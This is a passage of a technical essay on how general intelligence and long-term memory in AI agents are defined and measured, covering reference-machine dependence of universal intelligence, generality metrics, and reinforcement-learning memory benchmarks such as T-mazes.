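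Astra's results support different conclusions depending on the definition. Its ARC-AGI-3 score gives the claim some support if intelligence is defined as efficient learning. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These figures don't establish that it outperforms people at most such work. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that OpenAI's own definitions exposed serious flaws in the claims about Astra (*OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree*).

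A definition based on human abilities would require results in every domain, including memory across sessions. The AGI Society found no direct results for Astra on several proposed dimensions of intelligence. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, doubted that Astra matched all human cognitive abilities and expected it to fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do.

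The AGI Society also separated Astra's achievements from those of other OpenAI systems. Around the same time, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. Combining the two systems' abilities would give a profile that neither has.

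Aguilera Briones had found a similar pattern with older systems. He took the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several kinds of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under DeepMind's levels, the human-ability profile and Chollet's definition, and the result under economic definitions was unclear without evidence that AI was replacing workers. He chose and scored the definitions himself, so others might get different results.

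He concluded that better systems alone won't settle the disagreement, because the definitions measure different things. This is convincing while systems are as uneven as GPT-5 was. But a system that met all the definitions would leave much less to argue about, even if nobody agreed which was right.

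## Whether generality depends on the choice of environments

A profile of human abilities depends on which abilities the examiner lists, and a score under Chollet's definition depends on which tasks are in scope. Universal intelligence covers every environment that a computer could simulate, but it still depends on the choice of reference machine, which determines how much each environment counts.

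In the earlier example, the specialist A narrowly beat the more general agent B. Now suppose a second machine has a shorter program for the second environment and a longer one for the first, so that these two environments swap complexities:

| Environment | Value of A | Value of B | Weight, first machine | Weight, second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
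| Third | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| Score of A | | | 0.239 | 0.108 |
| Score of B | | | 0.220 | 0.277 |

On the second machine, B wins by more than two to one, although neither agent has changed at all.

### Why the invariance theorem doesn't help

Mathematicians have always known that Kolmogorov complexity depends on the machine. It usually matters little, thanks to the invariance theorem. A universal machine can run a translator for any other machine's programs, so a program for one machine also works on the other once someone puts the translator in front of it. The complexities of an object $x$ on two machines $U$ and $U'$ therefore differ by at most a constant:

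$$|K_U(x) - K_{U'}(x)| \le c$$

The constant $c$ depends on the two machines but not on $x$. A translator of 1,000 bits makes almost no difference to the complexity of a billion-bit file. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of machine has little effect on prediction for a similar reason. A predictor that favours simple hypotheses makes a limited number of mistakes on any sequence generated by a deterministic program, and changing the machine alters that limit only by a constant.

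Universal intelligence doesn't have this protection, because it uses complexity as an exponent. Hernández-Orallo (2018) points out in *I.G* that adding a constant to the exponent multiplies the weight. In the example above, a change of 2 bits altered two of the weights fourfold. A change of 10 bits can alter a weight by a factor of 1,024, and a change of 100 bits by a factor of about $10^{30}$.

Bad initial weights are also harder for an agent to correct than for a predictor. A predictor observes the next symbol whatever it guessed, so it can learn from every mistake. An agent observes only the results of the actions it takes, so if its initial weights discourage an action, it may never get evidence that they were wrong.

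### AIXI with bad weights

Leike and Hutter used this weakness to make AIXI imitate any computable policy, however poor. They measured value with discounted rewards and scaled it to lie between 0 and 1.

They started with a policy $\pi$ and the ordinary mixture of environments $\xi$, and constructed a new environment $\nu$. As long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do, $\nu$ behaves exactly like $\xi$. The first time the agent does anything else, it goes to what they call hell, where the reward is 0 for ever. They then combined the two:

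$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$$

This is a legitimate universal mixture, because every computable environment keeps some weight. But $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same observations while the agent follows $\pi$, so no evidence can change their relative probabilities. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, AIXI permanently assigns a probability of about 99% to $\nu$. Deviating from $\pi$ is then worth at most 0.0099, so AIXI follows $\pi$ whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this kind of mixture a dogmatic prior.

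Suppose $\pi$ is "always guess 0" in the coin game. With fair coins, this policy wins a quarter of the time. AIXI correctly infers from the tosses that the coins are fair. Guessing 1 would win twice as often if there were no threat of hell, but AIXI never tries it, because that would risk a steady reward of 0.25 per round for an expected reward of 0.005.

Leike and Hutter could now bring AIXI's score close to the bottom of the original scale by giving it the dogmatic prior for a policy $\pi$ that collects almost as little reward as any agent can. They got the same result by leaving AIXI unchanged and changing the examiner's machine. Suppose AIXI's first action is "up". One easily programmed environment never gives any reward if the first action is "up", and always gives full reward if it is anything else. If this environment has 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every agent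 that starts differently scores at least 0.99. There is also a machine on which an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can.

They also designed a machine on which all agents get exactly the same score. For an agent with two actions and a lifetime of $m$ rounds, every program on this machine begins with $m$ extra bits, one for each round, that determine whether the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one. Every pattern of swaps has the same weight, so if "up" earns 1 and "down" earns 0, both earn 0.5 on average.

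Leike and Hutter concluded that universal intelligence is entirely subjective. They also call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence, and "relative" seems the better word. An agent has a score only relative to a machine, but once an examiner has fixed the machine, the score is definite and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Their constructions also imply that if two deterministic agents ever act differently after the same history, the first scores higher under some machine and the second scores higher under another.

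### No agent beats another everywhere

Without using any weights, we can say that one agent beats another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. No choice of weights could then rank it lower. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent beats it in this way. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal on any reference machine. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal over all computable environments, so Pareto optimality does not favour AIXI over any other agent.

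The coin game illustrates the proof. The counter beats the fixed guesser when the coins are biased, but it loses in a game that opens with ten tosses of two heads and then depends only on the guess in round 11. If the player guesses 1 in that round, the game pays the full reward from then on. Otherwise it pays nothing from then on. The fixed guesser still guesses 1 and gets the full reward, but the counter has switched to 2 by then and gets nothing. Leike and Hutter can build an environment like this for any pair of agents that act differently at some point. The environment only has to store a finite history and one action, so it is always computable.

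No agent therefore beats any other across all computable environments, and a ranking has to get its order from the weights.

These results also limit the best evidence in AIXI's favour, Hutter's theorem that its performance converges to the optimum in any class of environments where a single agent can do so in all of them. Leike and Hutter note that the theorem doesn't apply to the class of all computable environments, because no agent converges to the optimum in every one. It does apply to some smaller classes. If an agent can always return to any situation it has left, and it looks further and further ahead, its early mistakes do no lasting harm and its initial weights eventually stop mattering.

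An agent can also explore more than AIXI does. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does this, and its average shortfall from the best possible performance eventually shrinks to zero in every computable environment, whichever machine is used. But it has to try actions that it already expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Having the average shortfall shrink to zero is also a standard that an agent can meet by getting stuck somewhere so bad that no action makes any difference. Leike and Hutter didn't think it was clearly a good standard, and they left open what a better one would be.

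### Equal weights and the no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready show that search algorithms that never evaluate the same point twice all perform equally well on average over every possible objective function on a finite domain, if each function has equal weight. Equal weights may seem fairer if unequal ones are arbitrary, but they give no way to rank these algorithms by average performance.

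Suppose a program is given the binary digits 0, 0, 0 and has to predict the fourth. If all four-digit sequences have equal weight, 0000 is as likely as 0001, so either prediction is right half the time. The same is true after any other three digits. Averaged over all sequences, a program that continues obvious patterns does no better than one that always predicts the opposite.

The theorems also hold under block uniformity, a slightly looser condition than equal weights. Hernández-Orallo argues that the real world doesn't meet this condition. Animals and computers do learn, which they couldn't do if past observations gave no information about future ones. Many of these observations also come from physical laws and other living things, which don't behave like random strings of digits.

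This is a good reason to reject equal weights, but it doesn't determine which unequal weights to use, and that choice decides which learner is better. On a machine where 0000 is 2 bits simpler than 0001, 0000 has four times the weight, and a program that predicts another 0 after 000 is right 80% of the time. On a machine where 0001 is 2 bits simpler, a program that predicts a 1 does equally well.

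### Letting the environments vote

Simplicity weights also make most of the score depend on very few environments, which Hernández-Orallo criticizes. In the three-environment example, the simplest environment has 76% of the total weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) proposes comparing agents without numerical weights, treating each environment as a vote for the agent that earns more reward there. It covers only deterministic agents and environments.

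Comparing agents by majority vote, with one vote per environment, can fail to identify a best agent even with three environments. Suppose agents X, Y and Z finish in the order X, Y, Z in one environment, Y, Z, X in another and Z, X, Y in the third. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one, so no agent beats both of the others.

This difficulty is general, according to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Suppose a voting rule always respects a unanimous preference and ranks any two options only by how the voters rank those two. If there are finitely many voters and at least three options, the rule must let one voter decide everything. Here the voters are environments, so a single environment would decide how agents are ranked. Alexander shows why that is a bad measure. For any agent, another agent can play back the same actions without observing anything and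 earn the same reward in that environment. A recording of a grandmaster's moves would likewise do as well as the grandmaster against an opponent who always gives the same replies.

However, there are infinitely many environments, and with infinitely many voters Arrow's conditions don't force a dictatorship. Instead of counting votes, Alexander uses an ultrafilter, which is a rule for which sets of environments count as winning blocs. It has to satisfy four conditions:

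- The empty set is not a winning bloc.
- A winning bloc still wins if more environments join it.
- The environments that two winning blocs have in common also form a winning bloc.
- For any set of environments, either that set or all the rest form a winning bloc.

One agent is more intelligent than another if the environments where it earns more reward form a winning bloc. The third condition prevents cycles. If X beats Y in one winning bloc and Y beats Z in another, then X beats Z in every environment the two blocs share, and those shared environments also form a winning bloc.

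An ultrafilter without a dictator is called free. No finite set of environments is a winning bloc in a free ultrafilter, so a handful of simple environments can't dominate the result. But people can only test agents in finitely many environments, so no test they could run would provide evidence about which of two agents is more intelligent. Mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist but can't write one down explicitly.

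Alexander's method still depends on a choice of environments. Suppose one agent wins in all the even-numbered environments on a list and another wins in all the odd-numbered ones. The even-numbered environments are the winning bloc under some free ultrafilters and the odd-numbered ones are under others, and both kinds of ultrafilter satisfy the four conditions.

### General intelligence relative to a set of tasks

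Another response is to accept the dependence and include it in the definition. *The Relativity of AGI*, a preprint from January 2026, defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, a probability for each task, a way of scoring performance and a budget of resources. An agent has to satisfy nine axioms:

| Axiom | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Breadth | Reach a set score on all but a small share of tasks |
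| Adaptivity | Reach a set score on a task after limited practice |
| Transfer | Do better on new tasks after practising others |
| Compositionality | Usually manage two tasks combined if it can do each, with limited extra resources |
| Robustness | Lose little when a task changes in permitted ways, such as rewording |
| Autonomy | Succeed when given only high-level goals |
| Tool use | Do measurably better with tools than without |
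| Calibration | State levels of confidence that match how often it succeeds |
| Constraint adherence | Succeed while rarely breaking the rules |

For breadth, if $D$ is the distribution of tasks, $\theta$ the required score and $\delta$ the share of failures allowed, then

$$\Pr_{\tau \sim D}\left(\text{score on } \tau \ge \theta\right) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Oddly, an agent that gets full marks on everything without practice or tools fails the transfer and tool-use axioms, because both require its performance to improve.

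The paper's main theorem is that an agent can count as AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof puts all the probability on a task the agent does well, and then all of it on a task the agent does badly. This shows that the distribution matters, but not how much an agent's assessment would change between two distributions that people might seriously propose.

The paper also claims, in a second theorem, that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can stop an agent from being AGI, but the proof requires a change larger than the share of failures allowed. For example, if an agent may fail 5% of tasks and currently fails none, more than 5% of the probability has to move onto tasks it fails. A smaller change is enough only if the agent is already close to the limit. A similar theorem about robustness has a worse problem, because its proof works only if the axiom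 allows no failures at all.

The best-known claim in the paper's abstract is that no computable procedure can certify AGI. It relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs a 7. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. The paper argues that being AGI is a property of this kind.

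Even if that is correct, it rules out only a procedure that is always right about every possible agent. It doesn't rule out proving that a particular agent meets the axioms, or testing an agent on a sample of tasks. For example, if an agent passes 300 tasks drawn at random from the chosen distribution, an examiner can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than 1% of them. The paper also concludes that an AI system can't rely on certifying its own general intelligence while it improves itself. But such a system would only have to check its own successors, not every possible agent.

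It is also unclear whether Rice's theorem applies. The theorem is about programs that may run forever, whereas the paper's agents have limits on time and memory. If the list of tasks is finite, an examiner could run any agent on each task until its time runs out, then check the axioms directly. The paper doesn't explain why the theorem would still apply under such limits.

### Weights from the real world, or an agreed machine

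The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed weighting environments and goals by how likely an agent is to meet them, instead of by simplicity. One could in principle estimate these weights by observing the world, so they are not arbitrary.

They don't necessarily favour breadth, though. Suppose agents A and B spend part of their time in the first environment and divide the rest equally between the other two. A then has the higher average whenever the first environment takes up more than about 71% of the time. Few people would say that A becomes more general when it moves somewhere that suits it, although the average is a reasonable measure of which agent would be more useful there.

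Someone also has to decide whose environments to use. Hernández-Orallo points out that even people don't all face the same fixed set of tasks, let alone all animals. Tasks based on human abilities have the same limitation. For an AI system, the likely tasks depend partly on what its developers decide to use it for.

A different response is to look for a natural reference machine, as Markus Müller did in 2010. He imagined moving at random from one universal machine to another, with short translators more likely than long ones, and looked for a stable long-run share of time spent on each machine. The machines easiest to reach from all the others would count as the most natural. But he found that no stable distribution exists.

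Leike and Hutter also considered requiring short translators in both directions between a proposed machine and a reference machine. This should exclude machines with very short programs for bizarre environments, but the same problem arises in choosing the reference machine. The requirement is also not very strict. For the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the translator that runs the original machine on the bad one needs at most 7 bits. The translator in the other direction is longer because it has to describe the policy $\pi$, but a policy like "always guess 0" takes few bits to describe.

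Researchers could instead agree on a machine, as Legg and Veness did in a small way when they used BF for their test. This would make results comparable, and agreeing beforehand would prevent anyone from tailoring the machine to an agent. Leike and Hutter's worst cases need machines designed to produce them, so an ordinary programming language would probably avoid them. But rankings could still be unreliable, because a change of only 2 bits reversed A and B, and two ordinary languages can easily differ by more than that.

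### Generality as a sharp limit on difficulty

All these proposals are attempts to find the right weights for an average. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) instead splits general intelligence into two numbers, capability and generality. Capability is the level of difficulty up to which an agent succeeds. Generality is how consistently the agent solves tasks below that level and fails those above it.

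Hernández-Orallo and colleagues illustrate the idea with two agents that take six tests and get the same average score, 0.625. The first gets some marks on every test, and the second gets none on two of them. The researchers consider the second agent more general because it is consistently good at easy questions of every kind, though it gets much worse as questions get harder. The first agent looks more general only if one ignores difficulty, because it fails a particular kind of question at every level, even the easiest.

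Let $\psi(h)$ be the proportion of tasks of difficulty $h$ that an agent solves. Capability is the area under this curve:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$$

To measure how sharply success falls, they also calculate $M$, which gives more weight to success on harder tasks:

$$M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

Spread and generality are then

$$S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

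Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. The agents below all have a capability of 5:

| Success rate | $M$ | Spread $S$ | Generality $\Gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% up to difficulty 5, then 0% | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| 100% up to 4, 50% from 4 to 6, then 0% | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% at every difficulty | 25 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 0% up to 5, then 100% | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

For the agent in the second row, the area under the curve is $4 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5$. Tasks up to difficulty 4 contribute 8 to $M$, and those between 4 and 6 contribute 5, so $M = 13$. The spread is therefore $\sqrt{26 - 25} = 1$.

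An agent can become more capable without becoming less general. If the limit of the agent in the first row rises from 5 to 8, its generality stays infinite. To compare tests with different scales, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a normalised version of generality. It is 1 for an agent with a perfectly sharp limit, 0 for one that does equally well at every difficulty, and −1 for one that solves only the hardest tasks.

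If two agents both have perfectly sharp limits on the same scale of difficulty, the more capable one solves everything the other solves, so it ranks at least as high however the environments are weighted. The choice of environments matters because agents have gaps in what they can do, and in different places. Leike and Hutter's proof implies that some gaps are unavoidable if the tasks are all the computable environments. For any two agents that act differently, each has an environment where it gets the full reward once their actions differ, while the other gets nothing. So, if success means getting that reward, no scale of difficulty can give both agents a sharp limit.

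### Results for people, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measure to several sets of test results. In one test, 496 people tried to find routes through mazes that collected as many dots as possible. Their average normalised generality was only 0.31, and 13% had negative generality, which means they did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones. Some may have used a strategy that works only for certain kinds of maze.

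In another, 48 people and 12 computer programs continued series of letters from the C-test, whose difficulty is based on Levin's complexity measure. The people's average was 0.45, and the more capable people tended to be more general. Two programs built to follow arithmetic progressions were very capable, but less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that fit their method and failed easier ones that didn't. In this case, the generality measure shows that a program is a specialist, which an average score would not.

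The researchers also compared people, macaques and six neural networks at recognising distorted pictures of objects. People had the highest generality and capability. On the least distorted pictures, people and macaques were consistently right more than 60% of the time, but none of the networks were. However, the range of difficulty was small, and the results for people and macaques were group averages, which can make a curve look smoother than any individual's.

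Ten rats had to tell a new smell from those they had already smelled, with up to 72 to remember. Their generality was low because their success hardly depended on the number of smells. If rats had a fixed memory capacity, they should succeed up to some number of smells and fail beyond it, so this result casts doubt on the usual interpretation of the test.

The measure gives a stranger result for the experiment in which people and a Q-learning program collected rewards from moving characters. The two had similar capability, but the program counted as more general because its success fell more sharply as the environments became more complex. Yet people can do many things the program can't, such as read, cook and drive. The measure describes only how success varies within a set of tasks, so it doesn't capture how narrow the set is.

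### Whether the choice of difficulty brings the problem back

Suppose an agent solves every word puzzle and no number puzzles. One examiner measures difficulty by the number of steps in the solution, on a scale from 0 to 10. If half the puzzles at each level are of each kind, the agent solves 50% at every level, and its generality is 0.20. Another examiner thinks all number puzzles are harder than all word puzzles, so places the number puzzles above 5 and the word puzzles below. The same answers then give the agent infinite generality.

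The researchers' own data contain a less extreme case. They analysed 419 programs that identify an iris's species from the size of its petals and sepals. They first rated a flower as difficult if the flowers most similar to it belonged to other species, and the most general program was a type of decision tree. They then measured difficulty by how many questions a decision tree needs to classify the flower. The most general program was now a support vector machine instead, and the most capable program had changed too.

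An examiner can base difficulty on a property of the task, such as the amount of distortion in a picture, or on how many people or programs fail it. The second method makes an agent's score depend on the others in the comparison, much as an IQ score does. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer difficulty based on the task where possible, and recommend a range that includes tasks every agent solves and tasks no agent can solve.

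Hernández-Orallo suggests a universal scale of difficulty based on the complexity of a task's simplest solution rather than that of its environment. An elaborate environment with a trivial solution would count as easy. The examiner would give every level of difficulty equal weight and sample evenly from the possible solutions at each level, so that no single kind of task dominates.

The reference machine still affects this scale, but Hernández-Orallo argues that it matters less than in universal intelligence. By the invariance theorem, switching machines changes each task's difficulty by at most a constant. If an agent has a sharp limit at 1,000 bits of difficulty, changing every difficulty by up to 10 bits hardly affects its capability, whereas a 10-bit change could multiply an environment's weight in universal intelligence by 1,024. He acknowledges that an agent's score can still differ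 between machines.

For a specialist, the difference can be large. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible solutions, so there are far more tasks at high levels than at low ones. Suppose again that half the tasks at each level are word puzzles, and that a new machine adds 4 bits to every number puzzle and none to the word puzzles. The number puzzles at any level now come from four levels lower, where there were a sixteenth as many. Word puzzles therefore outnumber them by 16 to 1, and the agent that solves only word puzzles goes from solving 50% of the tasks to solving 94% at almost every level.

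## Measuring long-term memory through performance

A word-puzzle specialist that can't solve number puzzles loses points only to the extent that the test includes them. Forgetfulness likewise lowers a score only to the extent that the test requires memory, and researchers can build environments where no other ability compensates for it. The best known of these environments is the T-maze, which AI researchers borrowed from neuroscience.

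An agent starts at one end of a long corridor and sees a cue, such as an arrow pointing left or right. It walks to a junction, where it gets a reward of 1 for turning the way the cue indicated and 0 for turning the other way. The junction looks the same in both cases, so the agent has to remember the cue to know which way to turn. If both cues are equally likely, an agent that remembers has a value of 1, while an agent that forgets has a value of 0.5 however it chooses.

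Memory therefore strongly affects performance in this environment, but it has much less effect on an average over many environments. Suppose that mazes like this carry 4% of the total weight, and that two agents both average 0.60 on everything else. The one that remembers scores $0.04 \times 1 + 0.96 \times 0.60 = 0.616$, and the one that forgets scores 0.596, only 0.02 less. If the forgetful agent averaged 0.63 on everything else, it would have the higher score, 0.625 compared with 0.616.

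A total score can also hide poor memory within a single task. In a game called Passive Visual Match, an agent sees a colour, spends a long time collecting apples for small rewards, and finally has to go to the door of the same colour. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni et al., 2023) compared two kinds of agent on long versions of this game. One kind earned much more total reward, mostly by collecting more apples, but both chose the right door only about a third of the time, roughly as often as an agent without memory would.

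### Remembering the cue and learning to look for it

An agent can also fail a maze without forgetting anything. If the cue is behind the starting point, an agent with perfect memory that never learned to turn round and look at it will score 0.5. To separate this kind of failure from forgetting, Ni and colleagues defined two lengths for reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards.

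The memory length of a policy is the smallest number $n$ such that its choices depend only on the last $n$ observations and the actions between them. In a T-maze that lasts $T$ steps, the best policy has a memory length of $T$.

The credit assignment length measures how late the benefit of a good action appears. Let $G_n(h,a)$ be the expected reward over the next $n$ steps if the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$, and let $a^*$ be the best action. Then

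$$c(h) = \min\{n : G_n(h,a^*) > G_n(h,a) \text{ for every worse action } a\}$$

The length for a whole task is the largest $c(h)$ that the agent encounters when it plays optimally. If several policies are optimal, Ni and colleagues use the one with the smallest maximum.

They then built two mazes that differ only in credit assignment length. In the passive maze, the agent sees the cue at the start and receives a small penalty whenever it falls behind schedule on the way to the junction. Every mistake lowers the reward immediately, so the credit assignment length is 1. In the active maze, the cue is one step behind the start. The best first move is to go back and read it, but this doesn't affect the reward until the final turn, so the credit assignment length is $T$.

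| | Passive maze | Active maze |
|---|---|---|
| Memory length | $T$ | $T$ |
| Credit assignment length | 1 | $T$ |
| Transformer agents | Solved every length tried, up to 1,500 | Failed at 250 |
| LSTM agents | Began to fail at 250 | Failed at 250 |

A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has direct access to every step in a stretch of recent history called its context. An LSTM processes one step at a time and carries forward an internal state of fixed size. The Transformers succeeded in the passive maze, so they could remember the cue for long enough. They therefore failed in the active maze because they didn't learn that the cue was worth fetching, although someone who saw only the score could mistake this for forgetting.

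Ni and colleagues also estimated both lengths for existing benchmarks, and found that many memory tests also tested credit assignment. Others required less memory than they seemed to. One MiniGrid task can last 1,445 steps, but the best policy needs to look back at most 51 steps.

Because the best policy is often hard to find, they proved an upper bound on its memory length that depends only on the environment. The bound is how far back one has to look to predict the next reward and observation. It can be far too high. In a task called Repeat First, the agent has to keep naming the first item it saw, for up to 831 steps. The bound is the full length of the task, but the best policy has a memory length of 2, because an agent that was right on the previous step can repeat its last action.

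### Long-term memory relative to a context

Ni and colleagues gave their Transformers a context as long as the whole task, so the network could always look up the cue. In *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (2024), Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues don't count this as long-term memory. They first distinguish declarative memory, which carries facts from earlier in the same episode, from procedural memory, which carries skills from one episode or environment to another. They then divide declarative memory into short-term and long-term by comparing two numbers.

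The first is the agent's context length $K$, the number of recent steps it can process at once. The second is the correlation horizon, which measures the delay between an event and the decision that depends on it:

$$\xi = t_r - t_e - \Delta t + 1$$

The event starts at time $t_e$ and lasts for $\Delta t$, and the agent has to use it at time $t_r$. A decision needs short-term memory if its horizon $\xi$ is no longer than the context length $K$, and long-term memory if $\xi > K$. To test long-term memory, an examiner therefore has to make the context shorter than the shortest horizon in the task.

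One of their experiments shows what happens otherwise. They trained a Transformer agent on a maze-like memory task where the horizon varied from 7 to 22 steps. The agent did well with a context of 22 and also with one of 14, which suggested that it could remember things from outside its context. But when they fixed the horizon at 22, the agent with a context of 14 failed. The shorter corridors had hidden its forgetting, just as the other 96% of the weight did in the example above.

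They also trained a Transformer and an LSTM to imitate recorded behaviour in T-mazes of one length, then tested them on others. After training on fairly short corridors, the LSTM still succeeded on much longer ones, but the Transformer didn't. After training on corridors of 600 or 900 steps, the Transformer did well and the LSTM's performance collapsed. Testing only on the training lengths would have made the Transformer's memory look better than the LSTM's.

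The method is useful for finding out what a memory mechanism does, but it doesn't use "long-term" and "short-term" in their ordinary sense. The terms describe how an agent accesses information rather than how long ago the agent saw it. An LSTM has a context length of 1, so remembering a cue for three steps counts as long-term memory. Using a cue from 1,500 steps ago counts as only short-term memory for a Transformer whose context is long enough to include the cue.

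### Longer corridors and changing cues

Several newer agents pass the stricter test. *Decision Titan* (2026) describes a small example, a maze where the agent must use a cue from 6 steps ago with a context of 5 steps. A standard Transformer agent failed, but a version with an added memory that keeps learning while the agent acts succeeded.

At the other extreme, *ELMUR* (Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) reported a 100% success rate in corridors of up to a million steps. Its model processes the history in short segments and stores information in a fixed number of slots. Once the slots are full, it blends new content into whichever slot it updated longest ago. If new content makes up a share $\lambda$ of each blend, the original content's share falls to $(1-\lambda)^k$ after $k$ updates. With $\lambda = 0.1$, only 12% is left after twenty updates. The cue can therefore survive many updates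 only if $\lambda$ is very small or the model keeps writing the cue back.

Even with a delay of a million steps, the agent has to remember only one bit, left or right. Ni and colleagues acknowledged that memory length doesn't measure how much an agent has to remember. In a maze with eight arms and eight cues, the agent would have to remember three bits, and an agent that forgot the cue would be right only one time in eight.

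Remembering well also involves discarding outdated cues, not just retaining current ones. Someone who moves house, for example, has to stop using the old address. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a chain of T-mazes, where each corridor has a new cue that replaces the last. It compares an LSTM, a Transformer called GTrXL, and two agents with structured memories, FFM and SHM. The table gives the proportion of trials in which each agent completed the whole chain, for corridors of 10 steps or of random lengths up to 10.

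| Corridors | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fixed length | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| 10, fixed length | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1, random length | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| 10, random length | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The LSTM and FFM perform equally well with a single corridor of random length, but with ten such corridors the LSTM always succeeds and the FFM never does. Guessing would succeed about once in a thousand trials, so the LSTM's result can't be luck. Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute it to the LSTM's gates, which learn when to discard old information. A simpler recurrent network without gates did considerably worse, which supports this explanation.

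GTrXL's results are harder to interpret. With a single corridor, it did no better than guessing, although its context was longer than the episode. The researchers suspect that it had trouble learning from infrequent rewards, because it had a perfect score on another memory task that gave regular rewards and penalties. On that task, which involved finding a coloured cube on a grid, the LSTM succeeded only 52% of the time. In harder versions with several cubes that could jump to new places, every agent scored zero, so those versions couldn't be used to rank them.

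These reversals make it risky to summarise an agent's memory from one benchmark. Studies are also hard to compare because, as *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025) points out, their sets of tasks hardly overlap.

### Why low regret requires memory

The experiments show that particular agents fail without memory. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that, in partially observable environments, any agent with low average regret on a suitable set of predictions must have memory that distinguishes between histories that call for different predictions.

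The proof reduces prediction to betting. A test consists of a fixed sequence of actions and a possible outcome, such as walking to the junction, turning left and finding the reward. After a history $h$, the outcome has probability $p$. The agent bets for or against it, the environment carries out the actions, and the agent wins if its bet was right. The agent may choose at random, so let $q$ be the probability that it bets for the outcome. Its chance of winning is

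$$V = qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

The margin $m = |p - \tfrac12|$ measures how far the outcome is from a coin toss. The better bet wins with probability $\tfrac12 + m$ and the worse one with probability $\tfrac12 - m$. If $w$ is the probability that the agent makes the worse bet, then

$$V = (1-w)\left(\tfrac12 + m\right) + w\left(\tfrac12 - m\right) = \tfrac12 + m - 2mw$$

Nayebi measures regret as a fraction of the best possible value, $V^* = \tfrac12 + m$:

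$$\delta = 1 - \frac{V}{V^*} = \frac{2mw}{\tfrac12 + m} = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

With a margin of 0.4, the last fraction is $1.6/1.8 = 0.889$. An agent that always makes the worse bet therefore has a regret of 0.889, and one that does so a tenth of the time has a regret of 0.089. Low regret on bets with a clear answer means the agent usually makes the better bet.

Now take two histories that end with the same observation. After the first, the outcome has a probability of 0.9, and after the second it has a probability of 0.1. The right bets are opposite, each with a margin of 0.4. An agent that can't tell the histories apart has to use the same $q$ after both. It makes the worse bet with probability $1-q$ after the first and $q$ after the second, and these average to one half whatever $q$ is. Its average regret on the pair is therefore

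$$\tfrac12 \times 0.889 = 0.444$$

Randomising doesn't lower the average regret. Always betting for the outcome gives regrets of 0 and 0.889, and tossing a coin gives 0.444 in both cases. The average regret is higher if the margins are larger than 0.4. The T-maze is the limiting case, where the cue fully determines the correct choice and an agent that forgets it loses half of the best possible value.

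To get the full theorem, Nayebi averages over many pairs of histories and many tests. Let $A$ be the probability that a randomly drawn pair and test have two features: the agent's memory is the same after both histories, and the test calls for opposite bets with margins of at least $\gamma$. Then the average regret satisfies

$$\bar\delta \ge \frac{A}{2} \cdot \frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.4$, an agent whose average regret is at most 0.01 can confuse such histories in at most 2.25% of draws. The theorem applies to any internal mechanism, and the agent need not be optimal or deterministic.

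Nayebi calls the required memory "belief-like". A belief state gives the probability of each hidden state of the environment, given the history so far. Researchers have known for decades that an agent with the right belief state has all it needs to act optimally. Nayebi shows that a capable agent also needs some of the distinctions that a belief state makes.

In the coin game, for example, an agent might bet on whether the next toss will show two heads. The probability is 81% with biased coins and 25% with fair ones. Two histories can both end with a toss of two heads, even though the earlier tosses make bias very likely in one and very unlikely in the other. An agent that remembers only the last toss must bet the same way after both, so its average regret across the two histories is at least about 0.33. The counter avoids this with a simple form of memory, its tally.

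### Only the distinctions that matter to the score

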